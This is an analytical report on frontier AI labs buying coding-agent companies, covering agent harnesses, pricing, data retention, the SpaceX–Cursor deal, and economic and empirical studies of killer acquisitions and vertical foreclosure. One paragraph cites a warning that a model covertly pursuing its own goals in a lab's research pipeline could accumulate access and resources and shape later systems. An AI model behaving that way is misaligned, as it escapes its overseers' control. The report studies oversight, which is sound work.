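# Will frontier AI labs absorb independent agent companies, and what happens to oversight?

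## The companies, the deals and the question of oversight

A coding agent is a program that takes a request in ordinary language, such as to fix a bug, and carries it out by reading and editing files and running commands on a computer. Frontier labs, the companies that train the strongest general-purpose AI models, sell their own coding agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Agent companies, whose main product is an agent or the software around one, sell them too, but usually buy the underlying model from a lab. Cursor was among the best known of these companies until August 2026, when SpaceX, which owns the frontier lab SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), completed its $60 billion purchase of the company.

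The labs also use coding agents to build their next models, mostly out of public view. If a few labs also buy the independent companies that make these tools, outsiders may lose one of the places where they can see what the agents do. Or they may lose very little, because the labs already have agents. To judge which is more likely, it helps to know what an agent consists of and who handles a request on its way to the model.

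### A model and a harness

An agent consists of a model and a harness. The model takes in text and produces text, but it cannot open a file or run a program on its own. The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory, files and a loop in which to act. OpenAI's Codex is a convenient example because the company publishes the harness's code and one of its engineers has described the loop in detail. His article, *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), follows a request to add an architecture diagram to a project's README, the file that introduces the project to readers.

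The harness first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of the available tools (one runs commands, another searches the web), a note on which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask permission, the name of the current folder, and finally the developer's request. It sends this prompt to OpenAI's server. The model first responds with a tool call, which here is a request to run the command that prints the README. The harness runs the command on the developer's machine, adds the result to the end of the prompt and sends it all to the model again. The cycle repeats, in some cases hundreds of times, until the model returns a message for the developer instead of another tool call. The main product is the edited file, which is already on the disk by then.

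Codex sends the model the full conversation at every step, so the harness carries the work from one step to the next. When the conversation grows too long for the model's context window (the most text it can process in one call), Codex replaces the history with a shorter version. The harness also limits what the agent may touch, but its sandbox, which restricts access to files and the network, covers only Codex's own command tool. External tools that a user adds have to enforce their own limits. Anyone who wants to know what an agent did, or to stop it from doing something, will therefore need access to the harness as well as the model.

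A user can point Codex at any server that accepts its request format, so the model and the harness can come from different companies. Agent companies' business depends on this separation.

### One request, from the developer to the lab and back

Suppose the developer types the same request into Zed, a code editor with a built-in agent, and picks Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 as the model. The editor is made by an independent company, also called Zed. Zed sends the request to Anthropic, whose servers run the model, and Zed's software carries out the tool calls the model returns.

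Zed publishes its own prices and Anthropic's. Models process text in tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. For a million tokens, Anthropic charges $8 for input and $40 for output, while Zed bills its users $8.80 and $44. A job with a million tokens of input and 50,000 of output would cost the developer $11. At list prices, Anthropic gets $10 of that and Zed keeps $1, which goes toward infrastructure, support and higher usage limits rather than profit. Long jobs cost less than these rates suggest because each step resends text that Anthropic's servers have already processed, and Anthropic charges only $0.20 per million tokens to read that text from its cache. Zed adds 10% to that price too, so the split does not change.

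Who keeps a record of the exchange depends on the model. According to Zed's *AI Privacy*, the company stores no prompts or code by default, and its contracts require the labs to store none either. For most models, neither Zed nor the lab keeps a log, and only the developer would have any full record of what the agent did.

Anthropic makes an exception for its strongest models. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists six of them, including Fable 5.2, whose prompts and outputs the company keeps for at least 30 days on every platform. Its reason is that some misuse becomes visible only across many requests. Zed cannot opt out. Anthropic has begun to relax the rule for businesses with strict privacy duties. Eligible customers can use the Fable models without retention for a limited time. Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which has a phased start from fall 2026, lets customers hold the monitoring data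 in cloud storage they control.

Cursor sees more of the traffic than Zed does. A Cursor user can pay the lab directly with an API key, the credential for an account with the lab, but Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview* says the requests still pass through Cursor's servers, which assemble the final prompt. If the user turns Privacy Mode off, Cursor may store code, prompts and editing actions and train its own models on them. According to Cursor's *Privacy and data*, large customers can get audit logs of how their staff use AI. Customers can also run an agent's tools on their own machines, though the agent loop stays in Cursor's cloud. None of these settings affects Anthropic's 30-day record. Cursor's *Claude Fable 5.1* says this is why Cursor keeps that model switched off for enterprise customers until an administrator accepts Anthropic's terms.

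A single request can therefore leave records with the customer, the agent company and the lab, and each firm has its own reasons to examine them. When a lab's engineer uses the lab's own agent running on its own model, one company fills all three roles.

### Suppliers that are also competitors

Anthropic sells Fable 5.2 to Zed, and it also sells Claude Code to the developers Zed wants as customers. OpenAI does the same with its GPT models and Codex. *SpaceX will officially acquire Cursor for $60 billion* (Nusca, 2026) lists Claude Code and Codex among the products that SpaceX hoped to compete with, along with Microsoft's GitHub Copilot and Google's Jules.

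The technology news site The Decoder reported that a $200-a-month subscription to Claude Code may consume up to $5,000 of computing. That figure is a ceiling for heavy users and is little guide to average use. Still, an agent company that pays by the token would struggle to match such an offer, and The Decoder concluded that such companies have barely any margin left. It added that tools like Cursor's editor could become redundant as the models take over more of the work.

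The lab also has reasons to keep agent companies in business. In the worked example above, Anthropic collected $10 of the developer's $11 without having to find or support the customer. Driving Zed out of business would be profitable only if enough of its users moved to Claude Code rather than to Codex or Jules. Agent companies can also protect themselves. Zed offers models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so a user who dislikes one lab's price can switch models without changing editors. Before its sale, Cursor had about 20 researchers working on Composer, a family of models it built on open ones such as DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen. Composer 1.5 became the second most popular model on Cursor's platform, and running it cost Cursor far less than buying access to Anthropic's large models.

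The frontier labs are far larger than the independent agent companies. In June 2026 The Decoder reported on an analysis by The Information, a business publication, of 34 leading AI start-ups with close to $80 billion in combined annual revenue. Anthropic and OpenAI accounted for 89% of that total. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, had passed $500 million. The labs' share is somewhat inflated because both share part of their revenue with cloud partners, but no plausible correction would bring the agent companies near them.

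A supplier can also stop providing models to an agent company. On August 28, 2026, two weeks after SpaceX's purchase of Cursor closed, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it would stop providing models to Cursor in November. OpenAI said it acted out of distrust because other companies of Elon Musk, who controls SpaceX, had broken contracts with it, and the announcement did not cite competition as a reason. OpenAI missed that deadline, and on December 2 it announced a new agreement that keeps its models available (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build*).

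### What counts as absorption

Absorption means that a frontier lab gains control of an agent company, or takes over its core team and technology, whatever the legal form. In the simplest case, the lab buys the whole company and gets its staff, code, customer contracts and whatever data those contracts allow it to keep.

In an acquihire, the lab hires the founders and key engineers and often pays to license the technology, but does not buy the company. The remaining staff continue the product or wind it down. The deal may leave the company barely able to compete, but because its shares don't change hands, the rules on which deals a buyer must report to the authorities are hard to apply.

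A lab can also take a minority stake in an agent company, or sign a supply contract under which the company uses only that lab's models. Either way, the company keeps its name and management. It would be a stretch to call a small stake with no say in decisions absorption, but the word fits once the lab can in practice decide what the company builds or whose models it offers.

These forms overlap. Cursor (2026) described its sale as the end of a process that started in April, when it announced a partnership with SpaceXAI to speed up the training of its models. It expected the full purchase to give it access to what it called the largest fleet of GPUs in the world. Ordinary supply contracts can also affect a sale. OpenAI's contract with Cursor was not exclusive, but it let OpenAI cancel within a limited period after a change of owner, which any prospective buyer of Cursor had to take into account.

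A deal's effects depend on its legal form and on whether the two firms were rivals or one supplied the other. Buying a rival leaves customers with one fewer seller, while buying a supplier or a customer leaves the number of sellers the same but changes the incentives. Economists call common ownership of a supplier and its customer vertical integration. The usual fear about it is foreclosure, in which the merged firm refuses to serve its own product's rivals or serves them on worse terms. For example, a lab that owned a popular coding agent might give other agents its new models late. It might also shut other labs' models out of the agent it had bought.

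Cursor was both a rival and a customer to SpaceX. It competed with Grok Build, SpaceXAI's existing coding tool, and its Composer model made it a small rival to the Grok models. Its many users were also an obvious market for those models. SpaceX has since put the Grok Build name on Cursor itself. The editor still carries OpenAI's models, so the feared foreclosure has not happened, at least in that respect.

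### Why the tools of AI research are a special case

Consolidation among makers of coding agents could do harm beyond higher prices or worse products, because AI labs use these agents to build AI systems. If one company bought most makers of payroll software, the harm would mostly be limited to price and quality. Coding agents are part of AI R&D tooling, which also includes the environments where agents' code runs, code storage, experiment trackers and testing software. ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works* reports that OpenAI's engineers give Codex repetitive jobs such as restructuring code, writing tests and sorting through urgent fault reports. Google was already generating more than a quarter of its new code with AI in 2024.

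This creates a feedback loop in which a better agent speeds up the lab's research, the research yields a better model, and the better model goes back into the agent. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) went through the prospectus for Anthropic's stock-market listing in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. He concluded that the company's core plan is "closing the loop", with AI that improves AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do this.

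In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) argue that such a loop could let the leading lab extend its lead, which would give it a reason to keep its best systems for itself instead of selling them. They also warn that a model covertly pursuing its own goals would be a safety risk in the research pipeline, where it could gather access and resources and influence later systems. These are arguments about where incentives lead, and Stix and colleagues acknowledge that there is little evidence on how labs use their systems internally.

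None of this shows that buying an agent company would speed up the loop. Anthropic and OpenAI already have strong agents, and a lab that wants a better harness can study Codex's published code for free. A purchase may bring customers, engineers or records of how programmers work, but it is unclear how much these would add to the lab's own research. The case that a purchase would speed up the loop is stronger for a lab whose agent lags behind, which is how Nusca describes SpaceX.

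### Internal deployment, external scrutiny and the questions that follow

Stix and colleagues define internal deployment as making a system available exclusively to the organisation that developed it. For coding agents, a more useful definition covers any use of an AI system in a lab's own work, whether or not the lab ever releases the system. This includes OpenAI engineers' use of Codex, even though anyone can buy it. The wider definition matters because a lab may run a familiar product internally with a newer model, broader permissions or fewer safeguards than customers get. Stix and colleagues quote the International AI Safety Report, a survey by 96 experts, on how labs use AI internally: "Very little is publicly known about internal deployments."

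External scrutiny is the examination of a system or its use by people who do not answer to its developer, such as regulators, evaluators, customers and researchers. A bank does this in a modest way when it checks Cursor's audit logs to see how the bank's programmers use Claude. Anthropic's automated review of the same traffic is not external scrutiny, because Anthropic made the model.

The first question is whether the labs are likely to absorb independent agent companies and, if so, how many and in what form. The answer depends on the incentives described above and on the record of deals since 2024.

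If labs absorb many of the agent companies, the effect on external scrutiny of risky internal deployment depends on how much scrutiny there would have been without the deals. The labs would still have run their own agents in private. An agent company can add to scrutiny of a lab's internal work only if it sees some of that work or its independence lets somebody else see it.

In merger review, a competition authority examines a deal and can seek to block it or attach conditions. The authority's task is to protect competition, but a deal could make a lab harder to oversee without harming competition.

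## Economic models of why a firm buys a rival, a supplier or a customer

A frontier lab that buys an agent company usually gets a rival and a customer in the same deal, as SpaceX did with Cursor. Economists have separate theories for the two. The theory about rivals mainly covers whether the buyer keeps the target's product going, and the theory about suppliers and customers covers how the merged firm treats other companies that depend on it. Both theories are much older than coding agents, and their predictions depend on a few numbers that differ greatly between a monopoly and a market with several labs.

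### Why a firm would buy a product and shelve it

A dominant firm has less to gain from a new product than a newcomer does. Some of the new product's buyers already pay for the firm's old one, so part of the new revenue only replaces revenue the firm already had, whereas a newcomer has no existing sales to lose. Kenneth Arrow described this disincentive in 1962, and economists now call it the replacement effect.

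The dominant firm also has a strong reason to keep the newcomer out. Two competing firms cut prices to win each other's customers, so together they earn less than a single owner of both products would. The dominant firm can therefore afford to pay more for the newcomer's idea than the newcomer could earn from it. Economists call this the efficiency effect and credit it to Richard Gilbert and David Newbery, who showed in 1982 that a monopolist has strong incentives to buy the patents a rival would need. The name is a little misleading, because the arrangement is efficient only for the firms' combined profits.

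*Killer Acquisitions* (Cunningham, Ederer and Ma, 2021) combines the two effects. In its model, an incumbent can buy an entrepreneur's only project, which is unfinished. Whoever owns the project then decides whether to pay for its development, which may fail. If development succeeds, the firms compete on price. The incumbent may want to own the project because of the efficiency effect but be unwilling to finish it because of the replacement effect.

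Suppose the incumbent earns 100 if the entrant's project never reaches the market. If the project succeeds, the incumbent and the entrant earn 40 each. If one firm owned both products, it would earn 110. Development costs 15 and succeeds half the time.

The entrant has an even chance of earning 40 and development costs 15, so it expects to gain 5 and goes ahead. If the incumbent owned the project, success would add only 10 to the 100 it already earns. It would expect to lose 10 (half of 10, minus 15), so it would not develop the project. If it leaves the entrant alone, it has an even chance of earning 100 or 40, which averages 70. Buying the project and shelving it keeps the incumbent's earnings at 100, a gain of 30, so any price from 5 to 30 suits both sides. Customers lose their even chance of a second product and lower prices.

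Even if the incumbent were certain to succeed, it would still shelve the project, because it would be spending 15 to earn an extra 10. The development cost matters more than the incumbent's skill. Shelving changes the outcome only when that cost is between 5 and 20. Below 5, the incumbent would finish the project itself, and above 20, the entrant would abandon it even without being acquired.

This is one reason to doubt that the model fits coding agents well. A harness is cheap to build compared with a drug, and Codex's is already public. The model also has only one entrant. If another team could build a similar agent a few months later, the incumbent would have to buy that one too, and any others that followed.

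### The same purchase with several labs in the market

The incumbent in the example had a monopoly to protect, and no AI lab has one in coding agents. Suppose instead that existing competitors already hold the incumbent to 45, and the entrant's success would still reduce that to 40. Shelving the project would then gain the incumbent half of the 5 difference, or 2.5. The project is worth 5 to the entrant, so the incumbent can't gain by buying it to shelve it.

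A deal might still happen for a different reason. The 110 from owning both products was a monopolist's profit, so it would fall too, say to 84. Finishing the project would then be worth 4.5 to the incumbent (half of the extra 39, minus 15), almost as much as to the entrant. Buying the project and finishing it would leave the incumbent 7 better off before it paid the entrant, so they could agree on a price between 5 and 7. Cunningham and colleagues prove more generally that the incumbent's decision about development gets closer to the entrant's as the number of existing competitors grows. The buyer still gains something from weaker competition, because it won't undercut its own second product.

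Having several possible buyers also creates a free-rider problem. Suppose three labs would each earn 4 more if a start-up disappeared, and its founders want 10 for it. The labs would gain 12 between them, but whichever one paid the 10 would get back only 4, so each would rather another lab bought it. In Cunningham and colleagues' model with several buyers, each has a reason to hold back, but the chance that at least one buys still rises with their number. The lab whose product is most similar to the start-up's is the most likely to buy the start-up in order to shelve its product. A lab that has a less similar product but is better at development can outbid it.

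The incentive to buy a rival and shut it down also depends on how long the incumbent's own product will stay profitable. Cunningham and colleagues tested the model in the drug industry and found evidence of such purchases. A drug company has less reason to make one when its own patent is about to expire. Coding agents have no comparable protection, and a lab that expects the next generation of models to upend the market within a year has only a year of profit to protect.

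These factors make shelving look less likely in AI than in the textbook case, though how much less depends on the lab. A lab with a leading agent has a lot of revenue to protect. For a lab like SpaceXAI, whose own coding tool was behind, an acquired agent would replace little existing revenue.

### Buyers who can finish what a start-up cannot

The worked example assumed that the entrant could raise the 15 it needed. *Shelving or developing?* (Fumagalli, Motta and Tarantino, 2020) drops that assumption. In its model, the start-up's project is worth more than it costs, but investors worry that founders with little of their own money at stake won't work hard enough, so they fund only start-ups with enough assets. The incumbent has plenty of cash but can't tell which start-ups are short of it.

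The incumbent can make a high offer, which every start-up would accept, or a low one, which only a start-up that can't continue alone would accept. In the example, a start-up that can raise the money would refuse anything under 5, while one that can't might take 1. If the incumbent buys the cash-poor start-up and develops its project, customers get a product that would otherwise not exist. If it shelves the project, customers lose nothing, because the start-up would not have finished it.

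The price is therefore evidence of what the start-up could have done alone. Fumagalli and colleagues conclude that a competition authority should generally block expensive takeovers and allow cheap ones, because this pushes incumbents toward buying companies that need rescuing. By that logic, the $60 billion SpaceX paid for Cursor suggests that Cursor could have carried on alone. The inference is weaker when several buyers are interested. A later version of *Shelving or developing?* adds competing bidders and finds that, if they intend to develop the product, they can bid up the price even of a start-up that could not have survived alone.

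For agent companies, computing power may matter more than cash. Access to SpaceX's GPUs was one of Cursor's reasons for selling. The later version of the model covers this case, because the missing resource can be anything the start-up needs and the buyer has, including management skills or a route to customers. But a supply contract could also have provided the computing power, so the need for it is a weaker argument for a full purchase.

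Expected acquisitions can also affect which companies get started, because investors are more willing to fund a start-up they think a large firm will eventually buy. Fumagalli and colleagues find that this effect can justify allowing a takeover after the product is finished, but only if funding is very hard to get, the incumbent would have shelved the project had it bought earlier, and the loss of competition is mild. The funding condition looks doubtful for an agent company with hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue, but more plausible for a small maker of testing tools.

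### Double margins and the cost of cutting off a customer

When a lab buys an agent company that uses its models, it can remove one of two markups. Suppose a lab spends $2 a month on computing for each user of an agent, and the number of users, in thousands, is 10 minus the monthly price in dollars. A lab that owned the agent would earn the most by charging $6. It would have 4,000 users and earn $4 on each, or $16,000 a month.

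If the agent belongs to a separate company, the lab maximises its profit by charging that company $6 per user. The agent company then maximises its own profit by charging users $8, which leaves only 2,000 users. The lab earns $8,000 and the agent company $4,000. Each firm sets its price without counting the profit the other loses when a user leaves. Economists call this double marginalisation. A merger would lower the price users pay to $6, double the number of users and raise total profit from $12,000 to $16,000.

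Removing the second markup is the main argument in favour of vertical mergers, and the argument is weaker when that markup is small. If Anthropic bought Zed, it could remove only Zed's 10% markup, and any larger price cut would have to come out of Anthropic's own margin. The two firms could also get the same result by contract, with Anthropic selling Zed access at cost in return for a fixed monthly fee.

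Owning an agent also gives the lab a reason to stop supplying other agent companies. Suppose the lab earns 6 per user when it supplies an agent company and 20 per user of its own agent. If it cuts the company off, it loses 6 on each of the company's users and earns 20 on each one who switches to the lab's agent. The cutoff is profitable only if more than 30% (6/20) of those users switch.

Access to other labs' models makes this much harder. Suppose an agent company has 100 users and only one possible supplier. If that lab cuts it off, all 100 users have to leave. If half of them choose the lab's own agent, the lab earns 1,000 and gives up 600. Now suppose the company can switch to another lab's model and keeps 70 users. If half of the 30 who leave choose the first lab's agent, that lab gains 15 users, who bring in 300, and it still gives up 600. If half of those who leave choose its agent,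 the lab profits from the cutoff only when more than 60 of the 100 users leave.

By the same arithmetic, an acquisition can make a cutoff profitable. A lab whose own agent would pick up 20% of the users has no reason to cut supply. If it buys a second popular agent that would pick up another 15%, the total rises to 35%, above the 30% needed for a cutoff to pay off. But the assumed 20 per user may be far too high for heavy users on flat subscriptions. If a lab earns less on these users than it would by supplying another company's agent, a cutoff loses money even if all of them switch to the lab's agent.

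### Worse service instead of refusal

A lab can give an agent company slower responses, tighter usage limits or a shorter context window than its own agent gets, which is less noticeable than refusing service. *The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson, 2026) models when this would be profitable. In the model, a single lab supplies identical companies and also sells its own product. A fraction α of each product's quality comes from the lab's service, and the rest from the developer's own work. The lab sets an access fee and the quality of service for itself and for its rivals. The rivals then decide whether to enter, and users choose among the products according to the logit formula, in which a product's share rises smoothly with its quality and falls with its price.

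In this model, the lab gives its rivals worse service than its own product when

α × m × S × (1 − S + s) > p × ρ × η ÷ q

On the left, m is the lab's profit margin on its own product, S is that product's market share and s is the share of each rival. Together they measure what the lab gains by drawing users to its own product. On the right, p is the access fee, ρ is the chance that a rival enters, η is how strongly that chance responds to the quality of service, and q is the quality the rivals get. Together they measure the fees the lab loses from rivals that leave or never enter. A higher margin on the lab's own agent strengthens its incentive to give rivals poor service, and a higher access fee weakens it. The option of switching to another lab raises η, because a company that can move its traffic easily will respond sharply to poor service. Besanson therefore expects the problem to be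 weaker where software can route requests among several labs.

Two extensions suit the AI industry. In the first, agent companies spend money building around a lab's model and would have to pay to switch later. The lab does best by treating them as well as its own product until they are committed, then worsening its service as far as it can without making them leave. In the second, the lab withholds its strongest model from some customers. Its advantage lasts as long as it withholds the model, and grows with the share of customers it shuts out and the gap between that model and the one they can use. Besanson's example is Anthropic's release of Claude Mythos Preview to about a dozen partners in April 2026. That restriction had a safety reason as well as a possible commercial one, since the model had dangerous hacking abilities and the partners included Google and Microsoft, which compete with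 Anthropic.

Two of the model's assumptions probably exaggerate the danger. The model has only one supplier, but agent companies can choose among at least three. Each rival in the model also pays a flat fee for access, whereas Anthropic charges Zed by the token. A lab paid by the token loses revenue as soon as its rival's users start leaving, well before the rival closes down.

The paper's numerical results deserve less weight than its logic. Besanson reports an implied gap in service quality of about 0.27 for Google, on a scale from 0 to 1. But with the values listed for Google (an α of 0.80, a margin of 0.40 and 20 rivals), the paper's formula gives at most about 0.08, even if bad service cost Google no access fees. Besanson presents the figures as a rough ranking of risk rather than as estimates, but this discrepancy makes them a weak basis even for a ranking.

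Besanson argues that it would make little sense for Anthropic to degrade service to the businesses and developers who used its models for the sake of its consumer chatbot, because they provided about 80% of its revenue. Besanson sees more risk in coding, because Claude Code had 54% of its market segment and competed with tools built on the same models. Besanson found no public evidence as of April 2026 that Anthropic favoured its own agent. Such evidence would be hard to interpret. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.7, developers complained that Opus 4.6 had got worse, and some suspected that Anthropic had moved computing power elsewhere. Anthropic denied doing so deliberately, and a shortage of capacity could look the same as favouritism from outside.

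### When integration leaves users better off

A merged firm may also stop using other labs' models in the agent it has bought. In *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) weigh that loss against the gain from removing a markup. In the first period of their two-period economic model, one lab supplies a company that adapts the lab's model into a product (the paper gives Cursor as an example). In the second, another lab arrives with a cheap alternative.

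The more people use the product in the first period, the more the company learns about the original lab's model and the less it costs to adapt that model again. Xu and colleagues call this advantage for the original lab the data flywheel. Openness weakens the advantage, because whatever the original lab publishes about its model also makes the newcomer's model easier to adapt. In the paper, a merger means that the company no longer pays the lab a fee and has to use the lab's model in both periods.

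The merger raises joint profit, consumer benefit and total welfare if the flywheel is strong enough, and can lower all three if it is weak. Under the paper's formulas, with its illustrative values and no flywheel, a merger doubles product quality in the first period, from about 3.1 to 6.3. But it cuts quality in the second period from 14.1 to 6.3, because the company would otherwise have switched to the newcomer's model. With the same illustrative values, users benefit overall across the two periods only if experience from the first period roughly halves the cost of adapting the lab's model in the second.

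It is uncertain how far this applies to Anthropic or OpenAI. The newcomer's large advantage in the example comes from the original lab's openness, and these labs keep their main models closed. The economic model also treats the labs' underlying AI models as equally capable. Xu and colleagues cite Alibaba as a reference case because it both publishes its Qwen models and sells access to them. Losing the option to build on open models could still be a substantial loss for a company like Cursor, which built its own models that way.

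In a later version of the paper, the merged firm can use the newcomer's model for some of its work. The merger is then less harmful, or more beneficial, than it would be if the firm excluded rival models completely. So it is relevant that Cursor still carries OpenAI's models under SpaceX's ownership, although what matters for users is how readily Cursor sends work to those models. Xu and colleagues caution that their results can't settle whether any particular merger is good or bad.

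### What to look for after a deal

Several labs sell agents, and many agent companies offer models from more than one lab, so these theories suggest that a lab that buys an agent company is more likely to keep developing its product than to shelve it. They also suggest that the lab is more likely to give rivals poorer service than to refuse to serve them. Either prediction could be wrong for a particular deal, and each error would show up differently.

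Shelving is most plausible when a lab with a leading agent buys a close substitute that is still expensive to finish and has few other competitors. If the lab shelved the product, updates would stop soon after the deal and its features would not appear in the lab's own agent. A discontinued product is weak evidence of shelving by itself, because a lab can also close a product after an acquihire, in which it mainly wanted the engineers. If those engineers go on to build similar things for the lab, the lab has moved the project rather than ended it.

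The buyer is more likely to keep developing the start-up's product when its own agent is weak or when the start-up lacked something the buyer has, such as computing power. New versions will then probably keep appearing, perhaps under the buyer's brand, and the buyer will probably spend more on the product than the start-up could. Prices might still rise, because the two products no longer compete.

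A lab is more likely to give rival agent companies worse terms when its own agents would gain a large share of the users who leave those rivals, when it earns much more from those users than from supplying the rivals, and when the rivals can't easily change models. Rivals might get new models weeks after the lab's own agent does, or have lower usage limits. To check for this, Besanson proposes sending identical requests through a lab's own product and through the service it sells to others, at the same time of day over several months, and comparing speed, errors and usable context. Testers would need to start before an acquisition closed to learn what it changed, because a lab with its own agent already had some reason to favour it.

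## Studies of acquisitions that ended rival projects

The best evidence that firms buy rival projects to end them comes from the drug industry, where outsiders can follow a project after its owner changes. The evidence from software is more mixed. Large technology firms close most of the products they buy, but outsiders can seldom tell whether the firms keep using the technology.

### Following 16,000 drug projects

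Cunningham and colleagues studied 16,015 drug projects that 4,637 firms had started between 1989 and 2010. The projects came from Pharmaprojects, a commercial database that records patent filings, clinical trials and applications to regulators for drugs aimed at the US market, whoever owns them. The researchers matched the projects to records of company takeovers and found that, for 22% of the projects, another firm had bought the company that started the work.

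Cunningham and colleagues then identified purchases in which the buyer already had a competing drug or project. They counted a purchase as overlapping only if both companies' products treated the same condition through the same biological mechanism. Calcium channel blockers and diuretics, for example, both treat high blood pressure but work differently. A firm with a calcium channel blocker would therefore overlap with a start-up developing another one, but not with a start-up developing a diuretic. Nearly a quarter of the acquired projects overlapped with the buyer's own under this narrow definition.

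Firms rarely announce that they have dropped a drug. Only 14% of the projects had a reported termination, far below the true failure rate, so Cunningham and colleagues instead recorded whether each project had any development event in each year, such as a new patent application or trial registration. The average chance of an event was 19.9% a year. After a purchase by a firm with no competing drug, the chance was 2.4 percentage points lower, at 17.5%. After a purchase by a firm with a competing drug, it was another 4.1 points lower, at 13.4%. The study's main result is this 23.4% decrease from 17.5% to 13.4%.

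The comparison accounts for lasting differences between drugs by measuring each project against its own earlier record and against projects of the same age and type. In the three years before a sale, the projects that went to overlapping buyers were developing about as fast as the other acquired projects. But the estimate is imprecise, with a standard error that implies a 95% range from about 2% to 45%.

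A drop in activity could also mean that buyers slowed projects down without ending them. To check, Cunningham and colleagues counted the projects that had no development events after the sale. These were 14.9 percentage points more common after overlapping purchases. When they removed these projects from the sample, the gap in activity between overlapping and other purchases disappeared, so it came from projects that stopped immediately after the sale.

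### Weak competition and deals just below the threshold

Cunningham and colleagues tested whether shelving is more common where the buyer has few other competitors by splitting the projects at the median level of competition, two similar drugs already on sale. Overlap cut the yearly chance of development by 6.5 percentage points in the less competitive half, while they found no significant drop in the more competitive half. The difference between the halves is significant only at the 10% level, so it supports the theory but is not conclusive. They also found that overlapping projects fared better when the buyer's own patent was within five years of expiry, but that result comes from a small sample and appears in only one of two versions of the test.

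The best-known evidence of intent is that overlapping purchases bunched just below the deal size at which US law requires notification before closing, while other purchases did not. For most drug companies in the study, this threshold was $200 million in 2000 and moved each year with the size of the economy. Of the projects in deals up to 5% below the threshold, 94.6% had ended by June 2017 and 1.8% had reached the market. In deals up to 5% above it, 83.3% had ended and 9.1% had reached the market. Cunningham and colleagues repeated the comparison around an invented threshold that started at $150 million and found no significant gap. The pattern suggests that some buyers kept the price low enough to avoid questions from the authorities.

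"Killer Acquisitions" estimates how many purchases were made to end the target's competing project. It assumes that overlapping purchases are of two kinds. Projects bought in killer acquisitions are never developed further, while the rest have the same 17.5% chance of development each year as projects in non-overlapping purchases. The observed average of 13.4% then implies that 23.4% of overlapping purchases were killer acquisitions. Since 22.7% of acquired projects overlapped, killer acquisitions made up 5.3% of the total. That share rises to 7.4% if the other overlapping projects are instead assumed to have the 19.9% chance of projects that nobody bought. The two shares correspond to 46 and 63 killer acquisitions a year.

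The range of 5.3% to 7.4% therefore reflects only the choice between two benchmarks and excludes the statistical uncertainty, which is much larger. Cunningham and colleagues call the range conservative because some buyers that intend to end a project may still allow a little development, and because a buyer with a similar drug should be better at finishing the project unless it means to end it. Their simpler calculation, based on projects with no reported development after a sale, gives a minimum of 29 killer acquisitions a year.

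### Other reasons to drop an acquired drug

The effect of overlap was even larger when the acquired company had only one drug. This suggests the effect wasn't just due to buyers choosing among a company's projects, such as keeping the best two of five, which they might do for reasons unrelated to competition.

The buyer might also want the technology for use elsewhere, in which case its later drugs should resemble the one it bought. Cunningham and colleagues measured the similarity of two molecules as the share of chemical fragments they had in common. The average was 0.133. After an overlapping purchase, the similarity of the buyer's new drugs to the acquired one rose by a negligible 0.001. The buyers' new patents also did not cite the acquired company's patents more often.

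Buyers don't seem to have made these acquisitions to hire the scientists. Only 22% of the acquired companies' inventors went to work for the buyer, and those who did became less productive, averaging 4.57 patents in the five years before the sale and 3.16 in the five years after. The average for inventors who went elsewhere fell only from 4.36 to 4.09. These figures are for whole companies, since the patent records do not show who worked on which unfinished drug.

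Finally, overlapping projects showed no slowdown before the sale, and among deals with a published price, buyers of overlapping projects did not pay significantly less than other buyers. Both findings count against the explanation that the projects were already failing and were bought cheaply.

Economists Incorporated's *"Killer Acquisitions" in the Pharmaceutical Industry*, by the economist Jason Albert, raises an objection that these tests do not fully answer. A buyer that already sells a similar drug may recognise a hopeless project sooner and stop it earlier, without reducing the number of drugs that eventually reach the market. The test on single-drug companies does not rule this out, because expertise could help a buyer recognise a failing project whether the company has one or several. The results on competition are evidence against this explanation, since expertise should help equally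 in markets with many or few competitors, but the difference between the two kinds of market was only weakly significant.

Albert also disputes the definition of overlap. Patients may treat two antidepressants with different mechanisms as alternatives, while a pill and an injection with the same mechanism may not compete. Most early-stage drugs fail whoever owns them, so it is unclear how many of the dropped projects would have reached patients. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a ban on overlapping purchases would keep about 13 more projects a year in development, and only some of those would become drugs. Albert's conclusion that the evidence is strongly suggestive but not definitive seems fair.

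### What happens to acquired software

Software has no equivalent of Pharmaprojects, so researchers mostly check whether an acquired product is still on offer. *Mergers in the digital economy* (Gautier and Lamesch, 2021) did this for all 175 companies it identified as bought by Google, Amazon, Facebook, Apple or Microsoft from 2015 to 2017. It counted a product as discontinued if the owner had announced its closure, taken down its website, or stopped offering or supporting it under its original brand name. By September 2019, 105 of the products (60%) had been discontinued, most of them within a year of the purchase. Another 47 were still running, and the status of the other 23 was unclear. Apple had discontinued 79% of the products it bought, and Microsoft 50%.

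Gautier and Lamesch also found that products from younger companies were more likely to close. Products in the buyer's core business were about 20 percentage points more likely to close than others. A firm that wanted to remove rivals would behave this way, but so would a firm that wanted to add new features to its main product. Gautier and Lamesch say their data cannot distinguish between these motives.

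Toulouse School of Economics' *Killer acquisitions in digital markets may be more hype than reality* gives a much lower rate for the same 175 purchases, about 1 in 175, and cites Gautier and Lamesch for it. That number came from an earlier version of their paper, and they dropped it, along with their test for a killer acquisition, before publication. Neither 60% nor 1 in 175 is a good estimate of how often technology firms buy rivals to shut them down, because the 60% includes every closure and the 1 in 175 relies on the dropped test.

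Affeldt and Kesler (2021), in *Competitors' Reactions to Big Tech Acquisitions*, studied both rivals and acquired products. They identified 54 purchases involving an app on Google's Play Store, out of 203 made by the same five firms between 2015 and 2019. The buyers discontinued half of these apps, and the discontinued apps tended to be smaller. The surviving apps became free but requested more access to personal data.

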